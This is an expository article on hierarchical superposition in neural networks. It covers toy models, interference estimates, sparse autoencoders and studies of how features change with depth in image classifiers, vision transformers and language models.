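# Hierarchical superposition across the layers of neural networks

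## What is superposition, and what would it mean for it to be hierarchical?

An artificial neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers that a layer produces for one input are its activations. A layer that produces 512 numbers has 512 dimensions, and its activations are a vector, or point, in a 512-dimensional space.

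In superposition, a layer represents more properties of the input than it has dimensions. Each property has its own direction in the layer's space. These directions overlap, but later layers can still detect, with some error, which properties are present. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes and how. Researchers had already observed that networks tend to build up from simple properties to complex ones, such as from edges to objects in image models and from word fragments to topics in language models. "Hierarchical superposition" combines these two ideas. It is not an established term, and it can mean at least three things, each of which needs separate evidence.

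### Features, directions and interference

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a left-facing curve" or "is written in French". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which is too loose because it includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which is too strict because a network might pick up a chemical regularity that no chemist has noticed. They tentatively used the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron (a single unit of a layer).

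Most of the theory then assumes the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis each feature has a direction in activation space, and the activation vector h is the sum of those directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. For n features with strengths f₁ to fₙ and directions w₁ to wₙ:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

The simplest way to read feature i back out of h is to measure how far h extends along wᵢ, which is the inner product of the two vectors:

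⟨wᵢ, h⟩ = fᵢ‖wᵢ‖² + Σ fⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩, summing over every j other than i

The first term is the signal. The sum is interference, the contribution of other features whose directions overlap with wᵢ. Perpendicular directions have an inner product of zero, so they do not interfere. But a space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so a layer with more features than dimensions must have some interference.

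Two things limit the interference between features. First, the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so the overlaps between feature directions can be small. Second, features are sparse, meaning that each one is rarely active. Few sentences mention poodles, and on all the others the poodle feature has strength zero and doesn't interfere with other features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarizes this regime as active features ≪ neurons ≪ features ≪ possible patterns of active features, where ≪ means "far fewer than".

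### Overlap and recoverability

Any set of directions can overlap, including a set so tangled that nothing can be read from it. So a useful definition needs a second condition. The survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopts one from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. A set of features is in superposition if

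- every feature in the set overlaps with at least one other (a non-zero inner product), and
- a single decoder recovers all of them to within a fixed tolerance ε.

A decoder here is any rule that takes the activations h and returns an estimate f̂ᵢ for each feature. Its score on feature i is the share of that feature's variance that it accounts for:

R²ᵢ = 1 − E[(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²] / Var[fᵢ]

A perfect estimate scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The second condition requires a score of at least 1 − ε on every feature. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder (a weighted sum plus a constant) can reach that score, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can.

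Neither condition limits the number of features, so three overlapping features in a ten-dimensional layer could satisfy both. To capture the more interesting case, where there are more features than dimensions, Shi and colleagues define the packing degree as the largest number of features that meet both conditions at once, divided by the number of dimensions. It can't exceed 1 if the features' directions are all perpendicular.

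The smallest example of superposition has two features in one dimension. Let f₁ and f₂ each be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of each other. The features have opposite directions, so the layer's single activation is h = f₁ − f₂. It is 1 when only the first feature is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither or both are.

The two features contribute equally to h, so the variance of h is twice that of f₁. The best linear decoder therefore estimates f₁ from h with an R² of exactly 1/2, and the same is true of f₂. Making the features rarer does not improve the R².

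Now use a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Estimate f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). These estimates are correct when neither feature is present and when exactly one is. They fail only when both are, which happens with probability p². Dividing that error by the variance p(1 − p) gives

R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

The score is about 0.89 when p = 0.1 and about 0.99 when p = 0.01, and it tends to 1 as the features become rarer. The packing degree of this one-dimensional layer is therefore 2 if we allow any decoder and the features are rare enough, but 0 if we allow only linear decoders and set any tolerance below one half. The amount of superposition is defined only once we fix the decoder and the tolerance. Experiments on real networks often look for a feature with a linear probe (a linear decoder trained to predict one named property). The example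 shows that a mediocre probe score does not mean the feature is missing.

A harder limit arises when several features are active at once. If three feature directions lie in a plane at 120° to one another, a ReLU decoder can recover any single active feature exactly, whatever its strength. But if all three are active with equal strength, their contributions cancel and h is zero, just as it is when no feature is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

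### Polysemantic neurons and composition

People often treat superposition as a synonym for two other things, and both confusions matter when the subject is hierarchy.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Such neurons seem to be the norm in language models. According to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in the older, much smaller GPT-2. If a layer has more features than neurons, some of its neurons must be polysemantic. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if two features each have their own neuron and both directions are rotated by 45°, each neuron then responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back restores the original arrangement, so the features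 are not in superposition.

The same result can arise in less artificial ways. A small network can multiply x and y by working with x + y and x − y. An observer who varies x and y one at a time would find neurons that respond to both, even though the network has only two quantities to represent and more than enough room for them. Human judgement of what a neuron "responds to" is also unreliable. Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction look coherent about as often as those for a trained neuron. So the number of polysemantic neurons in a layer is weak evidence about superposition in that layer. Superposition probably causes a good part of the polysemanticity in real models, but nobody has measured how much.

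Composition is the representation of one object by a pattern of several features. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes it from superposition with an example of coloured shapes taken from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes. A network could give each of the sixteen combinations its own neuron. With composition, it would instead use eight neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represent a green square by turning on "green" and "square" together. With an extreme form of superposition, it would use only four neurons and assign each of their sixteen on-off patterns to one coloured shape. Both of these codes spread an object over several neurons, so both look "distributed", but a later layer can pick out everything green with a single weight in the eight-neuron code, while it generally cannot pick out a colour with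 any linear rule in the four-neuron code.

The two strategies also compete. A set of m on-off neurons has 2ᵐ possible patterns. If n features combine freely, they need 2ⁿ patterns, one for each combination, so at most m features fit. Up to 2ᵐ items fit if no two ever occur together, because each needs only one pattern. Real features fall in between. They combine, but only a few at a time, and the combinations that never occur leave room for more features.

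Finding "animal", "dog" and "poodle" all active on one photograph shows only composition. Whether those features also overlap depends on their directions. In Olah's sixteen-neuron code, the network has no feature for red, but a linear probe for "red" still succeeds by adding up the neurons for red circle, red square and so on. Similarly, a probe for "animal" could succeed on a layer that represents only individual species.

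### How sparse autoencoders estimate features

In a toy model the researcher chooses the features. In a trained network nobody knows them, and the most common tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is a second, small network that learns to rebuild the activations of one layer from a few active units out of a large set. It does this in two steps:

z = σ(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The first step turns the activation vector h into a much longer list z. Each entry of z is a latent, and the function σ, often a ReLU, sets most latents to zero. The second step rebuilds the activations by multiplying each column of the matrix D by its latent, then adding the results and a constant vector c. Training adjusts U, b, D and c to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small, while a penalty on the total size of z (or a hard cap on the number of active latents) keeps z sparse. The second equation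 deliberately has the same form as the sum of feature directions above, so if the hypothesis holds and training goes well, the columns of D estimate the directions wᵢ and the latents estimate the strengths fᵢ.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applies sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to InceptionV1, an image classifier whose early neurons researchers had already catalogued by hand. One of these neurons responded to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton's SAE split it mainly into three latents, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. When she trained more SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty, the third latent shrank and the other two grew, as we would expect if the neuron carried two features and the third latent was an artefact of the SAE.

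A latent is still only an estimate of a feature, however. Researchers choose the number of latents, called the dictionary size, in advance. One SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, had 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million were ever active, and neither figure is a count of the model's features. A latent may represent only part of a feature, or a general latent may fail to activate where a more specific one activates instead. This second error, called feature absorption, matters a good deal for any study of broad and narrow categories. More troubling, Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions hardly move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so good scores alone are weak evidence that the latents match anything in the network.

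### Convolutional layers and the residual stream

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of network, and "the features of a layer" means something different in each.

Image models of the InceptionV1 type consist mainly of convolutional layers. The activations of such a layer form a grid, with one vector for each position in the image, and the layer applies the same weights at every position. For each image, Gorton sampled the vectors at ten positions and trained on those. Each unit depends only on a patch of the image, called its receptive field, which grows from layer to layer. With filters three pixels wide, the receptive field is 3 × 3 pixels after one layer, 5 × 5 after two and 7 × 7 after three. A convolutional layer applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately. This encourages features to align with individual neurons, which Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis,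 though features often don't align with them.

Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them using the residual stream, a running sum of vectors at each token position. The sum starts with the embedding, a vector that encodes the token. Each layer then reads from the sum through a linear map, computes an output, and adds it back. Attention layers move information between positions, and MLP layers process each position separately through a layer of neurons. Because reading and writing are linear, rotating the whole stream and the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The residual stream therefore has no privileged basis, and it makes little sense to ask what one of its coordinates means.

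Whatever a layer writes into the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. The activations after layer 20 therefore contain layer 20's output and whatever remains of the original embedding and the output of the previous nineteen layers. A researcher who finds a simple word-level feature at layer 20 may have found something layer 1 wrote. An MLP layer also typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a fifty-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by about a hundred to one. This makes the residual stream a natural place to expect superposition, if it occurs anywhere in a transformer.

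### Three senses of "level"

A hierarchy of features needs an ordering, and the literature uses at least three.

*Extent* is the size of the piece of input that a feature covers. In an image, an edge covers a few pixels and an object covers many. In text, a word covers a token or two, while a topic can run over paragraphs. In convolutional networks, the receptive field limits extent at every layer. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) treats it as the key link between a feature and a region of the image. Early layers have receptive fields too small to take in whole objects, so some of the increase in extent with depth comes from the architecture, whatever the network learns. The true extent is smaller than the limit, since *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) found that the region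 with a real influence on a unit fills only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field. Transformers have no comparable limit, because a single attention layer can bring in information from any earlier token in the context window. If extent still grows with depth in a transformer, that growth is learned.

*Abstraction* is distance from the surface form of the input. The spelling of a word is near the surface, its meaning is further away, and the fact that a passage is sarcastic is further still. Extent and abstraction often increase together, but not always. For example, "This page contains no commas" covers a lot of text but is hardly abstract, and a single short word can have an abstract meaning.

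*Breadth of category* is the number of different things a feature applies to. "Animal" is broader than "dog", and "dog" is broader than "poodle". It is unclear whether features should get broader or narrower as a network gets deeper. A classifier that distinguishes dog breeds needs "poodle" at its output, so its later layers might hold narrower categories than its middle ones. Its features would then become lower-level with depth when ordered by breadth, but higher-level when ordered by extent or abstraction. A paper that reports "higher-level features in deeper layers" without saying which ordering it uses could therefore be right under one ordering and wrong under another.

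### Three separate claims

With an ordering fixed, "hierarchical superposition" could refer to any of these:

1. **Rising level.** Later layers represent features of a higher level than earlier layers do.
2. **Changing amount.** The degree of superposition, for instance the number of recoverable features per dimension, differs systematically between early and late layers.
3. **Same-level overlap.** Within a layer, the features that overlap with one another are mostly of the same level.

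A network wide enough to give every feature its own neuron could still go from edges to objects, so rising level doesn't require superposition. Changing amount doesn't require hierarchy, because a layer narrower than its neighbours has to represent the same features in fewer dimensions. Same-level overlap concerns a single layer, so it could hold in a network with just one hidden layer, where nothing can vary with depth. It could also fail in a network with a clear hierarchy. For example, the residual stream of a transformer may carry word-level features from early layers alongside abstract ones from later layers, and nothing in the architecture prevents them from overlapping.

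The research literature does not combine these claims. Shi and colleagues list the search terms they used for their survey, which range from "polysemanticity" to "computation in superposition" but do not include "hierarchical superposition". Their section on superposition across layers discusses a different possibility, that several layers jointly represent one feature.

Same-level overlap is the least obvious of the three, and there is some reason to think it is not random. The examples so far treated interference as noise, but it can also be useful. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text. This meant they knew the true features, and the features kept their natural correlations. Words that occur together ended up with overlapping directions, which helped the network reconstruct its input. When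 "December" is present, for example, the overlap raises the estimate for "Christmas", which is likely to be present too. With 200 dimensions, the words formed clear clusters by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when training penalised large weights. The names of the months, which belong to one level by any ordering, formed a circle.

But concepts at different levels of generality can also be correlated. Every poodle is a dog, so "poodle" and "dog" are correlated, and the mechanism that places "December" near "Christmas" would also place a narrow category near the broad one that contains it.

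## Why might layers at different depths pack features differently?

Representing an extra feature helps a network but also adds interference. If the balance between the two differs across layers, the amount of superposition should too. Elhage and colleagues studied this balance in toy models small enough to inspect completely. They varied how often each feature is active, how much it matters to the task and which other features it occurs with.

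### What the toy models found

The main model in "Toy Models of Superposition" compresses n features into m dimensions and then rebuilds them with a ReLU. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the sum of the features' squared errors, each multiplied by that feature's importance. In a real network, a feature's importance would be how much it improves the predictions. A floppy-ear detector, for example, matters a great deal to a classifier that distinguishes dog breeds.

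In one experiment, the model had two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When the features were always active, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions, however rarely the features were active.

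The smallest case shows how rarity and importance trade off. Take two features and one dimension. Each feature is active with probability p, the first has importance 1, and the second has a lower or equal importance I. The network could devote its dimension to the first feature and always guess the average for the second. This costs I times the variance of the second feature:

I(p/3 − p²/4)

Or it could use the opposite directions and ReLUs of the earlier two-feature example, which fail only when both features are active. If we add no bias (a constant inside the ReLU), each estimate is then wrong by the smaller of the two values. The square of that smaller value averages 1/6, so the cost is

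(1 + I)p²/6

Sharing is therefore cheaper when

p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

Two equally important features should share a dimension if each is active less than 57% of the time. If the second is only a tenth as important, the threshold falls to 16%. The trained models behaved similarly, switching abruptly between sharing and not sharing. In a larger model with 20 features and five dimensions, the least important features overlapped first and the most important ones last.

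Most evidence from real networks concerns neurons, so Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with ten features, five neurons, and a ReLU on each unit of the compressed layer. When features were active at least half the time, every neuron represented a single feature. When they were active roughly 20% to 50% of the time, the three most important features kept their own neurons while the next three shared two. Below about 8%, every neuron was polysemantic.

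The exact thresholds depend on the model, and the general effect of rarity is better established than any particular cut-off. Shi and colleagues describe a different toy model, by Scherlis and colleagues, in which features of middling importance share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, extreme values, and is 3 for a bell curve. A feature that is on with probability p and otherwise off has a kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, which is above 3 if the feature is on less than about 21% of the time. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the experiments of Elhage and colleagues and found that the boundaries looked quite different with other activation functions.

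Correlation between features has a more complicated effect. When two features always occurred together, the toy model made their directions perpendicular if it had room. With less room, it placed them side by side, and if they were also active often enough, it merged them into a single direction that represented their sum. Features that never occurred together got opposite directions. In a ten-dimensional model with two sets of ten correlated features, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular and almost all the overlap was between sets, so features that were active together hardly interfered with one another.

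This seems to conflict with the word experiment, in which "December" and "Christmas" overlapped because they occur together. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. The earlier toy data varied substantially along every direction, whereas a few broad patterns account for much of the variation in real text, and a network can capture those patterns by aligning related features. The number of dimensions also matters. They trained a ReLU model on 12 features whose correlations form a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the feature directions formed a circle with related features next to each other. With six to ten, the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve they no longer overlapped. So the same features could overlap with related features in a narrow layer and with features they rarely occur with in a wider one.

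### Interference depends on how many features are active at once

How rare do features have to be in a layer of realistic size? Suppose that k features are active, each with strength 1, and that their directions are independent random unit vectors in m dimensions. The earlier formula for reading a feature then simplifies, for one of the active features, to

⟨wᵢ, h⟩ = 1 + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩, summing over the k − 1 other active features

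To find the typical size of one term in the sum, rotate the space so that wᵢ lies along the first axis. Then ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ is simply the first coordinate of wⱼ. The squares of a unit vector's m coordinates add up to 1, and in a random direction no coordinate is larger on average than any other, so each square averages 1/m. The coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is zero and its variance is 1/m. The k − 1 terms are uncorrelated, which means that their variances add:

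variance of the interference = (k − 1)/m

With 512 dimensions and four other active features, the variance is 4/512 and the standard deviation is about 0.09, which is small compared with the signal of 1. If a later layer counts a feature as present whenever its reading exceeds 0.5, it will wrongly detect a given absent feature on about one in a hundred million inputs. With 100 other active features, the standard deviation is about 0.44, and the same threshold wrongly detects about 13% of absent features.

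The formula does not include the total number of features, n, but n still has a weak effect, because more absent features give more chances for at least one false detection. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* proves that a ReLU decoder can, with high probability, identify exactly which features are active if the directions are spread evenly enough and the average number of active features is at most of order m/log n. Going from 10,000 features to a million raises log n by half, so this limit falls by only a third. If recovery has to work for every possible combination of active features, the limit drops to order √m, even for some of the best-spread sets of directions.

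Feature directions in trained networks aren't random, but spreading them more evenly reduces their average overlap only slightly. The lower bound on total overlap in Shi and colleagues implies that the average squared overlap between n unit directions in m dimensions is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). For 10,000 features in 512 dimensions, this is only about 5% below the random value of 1/m. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) likewise found that the typical overlap in heavily superposed toy models shrinks with width as √(1/m). A network can reduce interference much more by arranging directions according to which features occur together, for instance by making the directions of features that often co-occur perpendicular. The formula may therefore overestimate interference on familiar inputs.

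### Do features become rarer with depth?

Layers at different depths might pack features differently because later features can be combinations of earlier ones. Suppose a later feature requires three independent earlier features, each active 10% of the time. The later feature is then active 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. A hundred earlier features allow 161,700 such triples, so a later layer has many more possible features, and each is much rarer. Since rare features interfere with each other less often when they share dimensions, we would expect later layers to pack in more features per dimension.

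But a layer with rarer features does not necessarily have fewer of them active at once. In this example, an average of ten earlier features are active at once. If the later layer represented every triple, about 162 would be active at once, and in 512 dimensions the interference would have a standard deviation of about 0.56. If it represented only 10,000 of the triples, about ten would be active at once, so it would have a hundred times as many features as the earlier layer with about the same interference. The argument therefore works only if the later layer leaves out most combinations.

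Training leaves out most combinations of features, because nothing pushes the network to give a direction to a combination that doesn't reduce the loss. But the combinations that remain are probably not typical. Fur, ears and eyes are worth combining into an animal detector because they tend to occur together. Suppose fur is present 10% of the time, ears are present in 80% of those cases, and eyes in 80% of the cases with both. The combination is then active 6.4% of the time, which is 64 times as often as it would be if the three features were independent and each present 10% of the time.

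Combinations that share members are also correlated, even when the members themselves are independent. If one triple is active, another triple that shares two of its members has a 10% chance of being active, compared with 0.1% normally. Later features would therefore tend to activate in bursts, and interference during a burst would be much worse than average.

Networks can build abstract features as unions of simpler features, as well as intersections. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out that a model could represent "living female soccer player" as an intersection of three simpler features, but could represent "athlete" as a union of features for different sports. A union is active more often than its parts. If three independent features are each active 10% of the time, their union is active about 27% of the time. Likewise, a detector for dog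 heads in any pose must be active more often than a detector for one pose. If later features are mostly unions, they could be less sparse than earlier ones, especially when "higher-level" means broader in category.

The width of the layer also matters, because quadrupling the number of dimensions halves the standard deviation of the interference. Image classifiers usually have more channels in their later layers, which would offset some of the extra demand. In a transformer, the residual stream has the same width throughout, but active features can accumulate in it. If each of 20 layers adds five active features to a 512-dimensional stream and no layer removes any, features read from the end of the stream are subject to the interference calculated above for 100 active features. A layer may also run out of width for computing new features before it runs out of room to store them.

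The combination argument therefore explains why superposition might increase with depth, but it doesn't show that this happens in general. Whether it does depends on how often each layer's features occur and which features occur together.

### Image models and language models

The best-known observations come from Elhage and colleagues, who compared their toy models with real networks. In InceptionV1, the fraction of polysemantic neurons increases with depth. In transformer language models, neurons in the first MLP layer are often already extremely polysemantic. This suggests that features can overlap heavily even in the first MLP layer, but it doesn't show an opposite trend, because they don't compare those neurons with ones in later MLP layers.

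One proposed explanation for both observations is sparsity. In an image model, later features are rarer than early ones. A floppy ear, for example, appears in fewer places than a simple edge. In a language model, the first MLP layer may help distinguish meanings of the same token, such as "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans. These features are close to the raw text, but each is rare. On this account, how a network packs a feature depends on how rare the feature is, and not directly on its position in the hierarchy.

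Gurnee and colleagues make a related argument about word sequences. Language models often receive a unit of meaning as several tokens, such as the two in "social security", and early layers may have to join them. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, far more than any layer has neurons, but only one pair can end at a given position in the text. For pairs, this means k = 1 in the interference formula. The active pair gets no interference from other pairs, and in 512 dimensions each absent pair would typically read as only about ±0.04. An image patch can contain several edges, a colour and a texture at once, so the same limit doesn't apply.

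They looked for this kind of packing in the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, which are open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each of 21 compound words, they searched for neurons that responded to the two words together but not to either one in other pairs. They found many neurons that seemed almost perfect, but on a wider range of text these neurons also fired on many unrelated sequences. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. This is good evidence that a group of polysemantic neurons can identify a sequence that no single neuron identifies reliably.

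Their evidence about depth is less direct. In an idealised model of word sequences in superposition, neurons have large input weights and strongly negative biases, which set a high threshold and filter out weak interference. The Pythia models show this pattern much more strongly in about the first quarter of their MLP layers. In the middle layers, the researchers found neurons that seem dedicated to a context, such as French text or Go code. They had expected context features to be likely to get their own neurons, since knowing the language of a passage is very useful and contexts can overlap and vary in degree. They caution that such a neuron could have other, very rare meanings that their tests missed.

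These experiments support the claim that early layers pack word sequences together, but they do not show that rarity is the reason, because Gurnee and colleagues did not vary how often the sequences occurred. For image models, Elhage and colleagues offered rarity as a natural explanation but did not measure how often edges and ears occur. They listed how to estimate feature sparsity in real models as an open question.

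Another weakness of the comparison is that much of it relies on polysemantic neurons, which do not always indicate superposition. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though the models had enough dimensions for every feature. Random starting weights favoured the same neuron for several features, and regularisation or noise then preserved the arrangement. The networks also differ in more than their data. InceptionV1 uses ReLUs, whereas Pythia uses a smoother activation function, GeLU, and Redwood's replication suggests that the activation function can change the point at which features start to share dimensions.

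Rarity is also hard to separate from mutual exclusion. If at most one of n features can be active at a time, their average frequency is at most 1/n, so most features in a large mutually exclusive set must be rare. But rare features can still occur together. To find out which property leads early language layers to overlap their features so heavily, an experiment would have to compare equally rare features that differ in whether they can occur together.

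## What features do the layers of image models hold?

The claim that later layers hold higher-level features is the oldest of the three, and most of the work on it concerns image models. Researchers described a progression from edges to objects years before they had tools for separating overlapping features, so the older evidence is about single neurons. Newer studies use sparse autoencoders, and some cover transformers.

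### Pictures and labels for single neurons

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, found what a unit responds to by running the network backwards. They passed an image through the network, set all but one activation in a layer to zero, and sent the result back to the pixels through the same operations in reverse. Pooling layers keep only the largest activation in each small region and lose its position, so the method records that position during the forward pass and uses it during the reverse pass. The resulting picture shows what in the image made the unit respond. The survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) describes such pictures as progressing from simple textures to complex objects in higher layers.

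The same survey warns that interpreting the pictures is subjective, since usually the inventors of a method look at its output and say what they see. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) adds that the recorded positions come from one image, so the picture depends on that image and doesn't show the learned feature directly. The features in the lowest layers also vary between networks. The first layer of an image model usually learns Gabor filters, which detect stripes or edges at one orientation, but in the network of *Striving for Simplicity* they appeared only in the third layer.

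In 2017, Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, which replaced visual inspection with a score for how well the regions where a unit is active match regions that people have labelled in the images. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) summarises the findings of this line of work: early layers of convolutional networks contain colours, patterns and edges, while objects and scenes appear only in later ones. In 2020 and 2021, a series of articles in the online journal *Distill* catalogued neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1. The best studied were curve detectors, each of which responds to a curved edge at one orientation. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, limited this project because they have no single place in a hierarchy.

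### What single neurons hide

Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the same five layers. She tested for curve detectors using artificial images of curves with many orientations and radii. At some orientations, none of the known curve neurons responded strongly. Some of her latents matched the known neurons, and others responded strongly to several of the orientations that the neurons missed. Together with the "double curve" neuron that split into three latents, this suggests that the network represents curves more completely than its individual neurons do.

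Another neuron, in the second layer, which the *Distill* researchers had been unable to categorise, separated into detectors for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrasts and complex Gabor patterns. A neuron in the fifth layer responded to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side. It separated into a general boundary detector and a detector for fur boundaries at the same orientation, so a broad feature and a narrower version of it had shared a neuron. Gorton believes all these examples are typical, but she doesn't claim to have surveyed the layers systematically.

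Her dictionaries had twice as many latents as neurons in the first layer, four times as many in the next two, and eight times as many in the last two. She chose these ratios in advance, so they aren't evidence that later layers hold more features per neuron.

After its first three layers, InceptionV1 splits each layer into parallel branches with filters of different sizes and joins their outputs at the end. To save computation, Gorton first trained autoencoders on one branch at a time, reasoning that the network would compute each feature in the branch with the most suitable filter. She later trained on the whole fifth layer and found that this was only partly right. The most concentrated latent had about 80% of its positive weight on the branch with 5 × 5 filters, some latents had almost none there, and many seemed to be spread over several branches. Curve detectors were unusually common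 among the concentrated latents. In a preliminary test on one of the last layers, most latents were even more spread out. An autoencoder trained on a single branch therefore misses part of many features.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, took up the next five layers and trained on all branches together. The latents that relied most on the 5 × 5 branch changed with depth:

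- In the first of these layers, they responded to complex geometric shapes.
- In the second, they responded to animals facing a particular way or standing in a particular part of the picture.
- The third had some of these and some general animal features.
- The fourth and fifth had features for particular kinds of animal, including types of dog.

Features seem to become larger in extent and more abstract along this sequence, while their categories become narrower, as we would expect in a classifier that has to distinguish dog breeds.

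Simple features were still present in the fourth layer Bozoukov studied, which is the ninth of twelve in the network. Colour latents there relied heavily on a branch with 1 × 1 filters. That branch processes one position at a time, which may be enough to detect a colour.

Bozoukov also gives examples rather than a full catalogue. He and Gorton both trained their dictionaries mainly on positions with strong activations, because most positions in an image show background and activate the network weakly. As a result, their dictionaries probably contain fewer background features than the network does.

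### When every layer can see the whole image

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, and treats each patch as a token. Receptive fields don't limit its early layers, so researchers can use it to test whether features still progress from simple to complex when the architecture doesn't force them to.

Dorszewski and colleagues tested this on four vision transformers with the same architecture but different training. They labelled neurons automatically with CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions. CLIP scored how well each of 20,000 common English words fitted each of 113,305 images, and the researchers gave each neuron the word that best matched the images that activated it most. They discarded neurons whose match was below the average for their layer, which left roughly 320 of the 768 neurons in each layer.

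In all four models, colour was the main category in the first layer and was almost absent from the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. ResNet50, a convolutional network, showed much the same order. Training made some difference. About a quarter of the labelled neurons in CLIP's late layers were labelled as activities, such as golf or cooking, perhaps because captions often mention what people are doing.

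The number of different labels also roughly doubled with depth, from fewer than 100 per layer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a layer full of distinct colour features would still get few distinct labels. Across all the models, only 45 of the words used as labels were colours, compared with 449 for objects and machines. Nineteen neurons in the first layer of one model were labelled "green". They might have responded to different shades, or to green with different textures, but single-word labels can't express those differences.

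The choice of neurons is also a problem. The 768 neurons that Dorszewski and colleagues labelled in each layer are the outputs of its MLP. The layer adds these outputs to the residual stream, where there is no particular reason to expect features to line up with single coordinates. By keeping only the best-matching neurons, they probably removed many uninterpretable ones, but they may also have removed features that have no simple name.

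In one check that doesn't depend on words, they took the five images that activated each neuron most and scored their visual complexity with a model trained on human ratings. Complexity rose steadily with depth in three of the transformers. The exception was DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, where complexity peaked in the middle layers, dipped, and rose again in the last.

### An annotation of 6,600 latents

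The most thorough evidence comes from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025). In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, they used human annotators instead of the word list and studied latents instead of neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer of three models: a vision transformer trained to classify labelled images, CLIP's image encoder, and DINOv2. Each autoencoder had to explain more than 85% of the variance in its layer. Deeper layers generally needed more latents, or more active latents at a time, to meet that standard, though the last two layers needed fewer.

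People usually interpret a latent in an image model by looking at the images that activate it most. Kim and colleagues found that this fails in early layers, where a latent may be active on a single patch and the rest of the image is irrelevant. When they also showed annotators the most activating patches, early latents that had seemed meaningless became consistently interpretable. Early layers may therefore sometimes have seemed hard to interpret because of how researchers displayed their latents.

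The study had two parts with separate samples. In the first, raters judged 640 displays per layer without knowing whether each showed a latent or a neuron. They answered whether it was interpretable with "yes" (scored as 1), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0). The raters were some of the researchers and 16 students with no background in the field, who each spent about two hours on the task. Both groups rated latents well above neurons in every layer. Ratings were generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle ones.

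In the second part, the researchers annotated 200 latents in each layer of each model, about 6,600 in total, and sorted them into categories. These included lines, shapes, colours, textures, objects, backgrounds and positions, as well as a "semantic" category for high-level concepts that a single word might not capture. Other categories held latents that seemed to respond to several unrelated things or to nothing recognisable. Low-level categories such as colour and line were prominent in early layers, and objects and other high-level concepts became more common in later layers. DINOv2 and CLIP showed similar patterns to the supervised model.

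Two latents illustrate this change. One in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside a single patch. One in the sixth layer is active on the foreheads of many kinds of animal, even though they look very different. The model could have combined patches in its first layer, but in these examples it does so only later. This is the best evidence so far that extent rises with depth even where the architecture doesn't require it.

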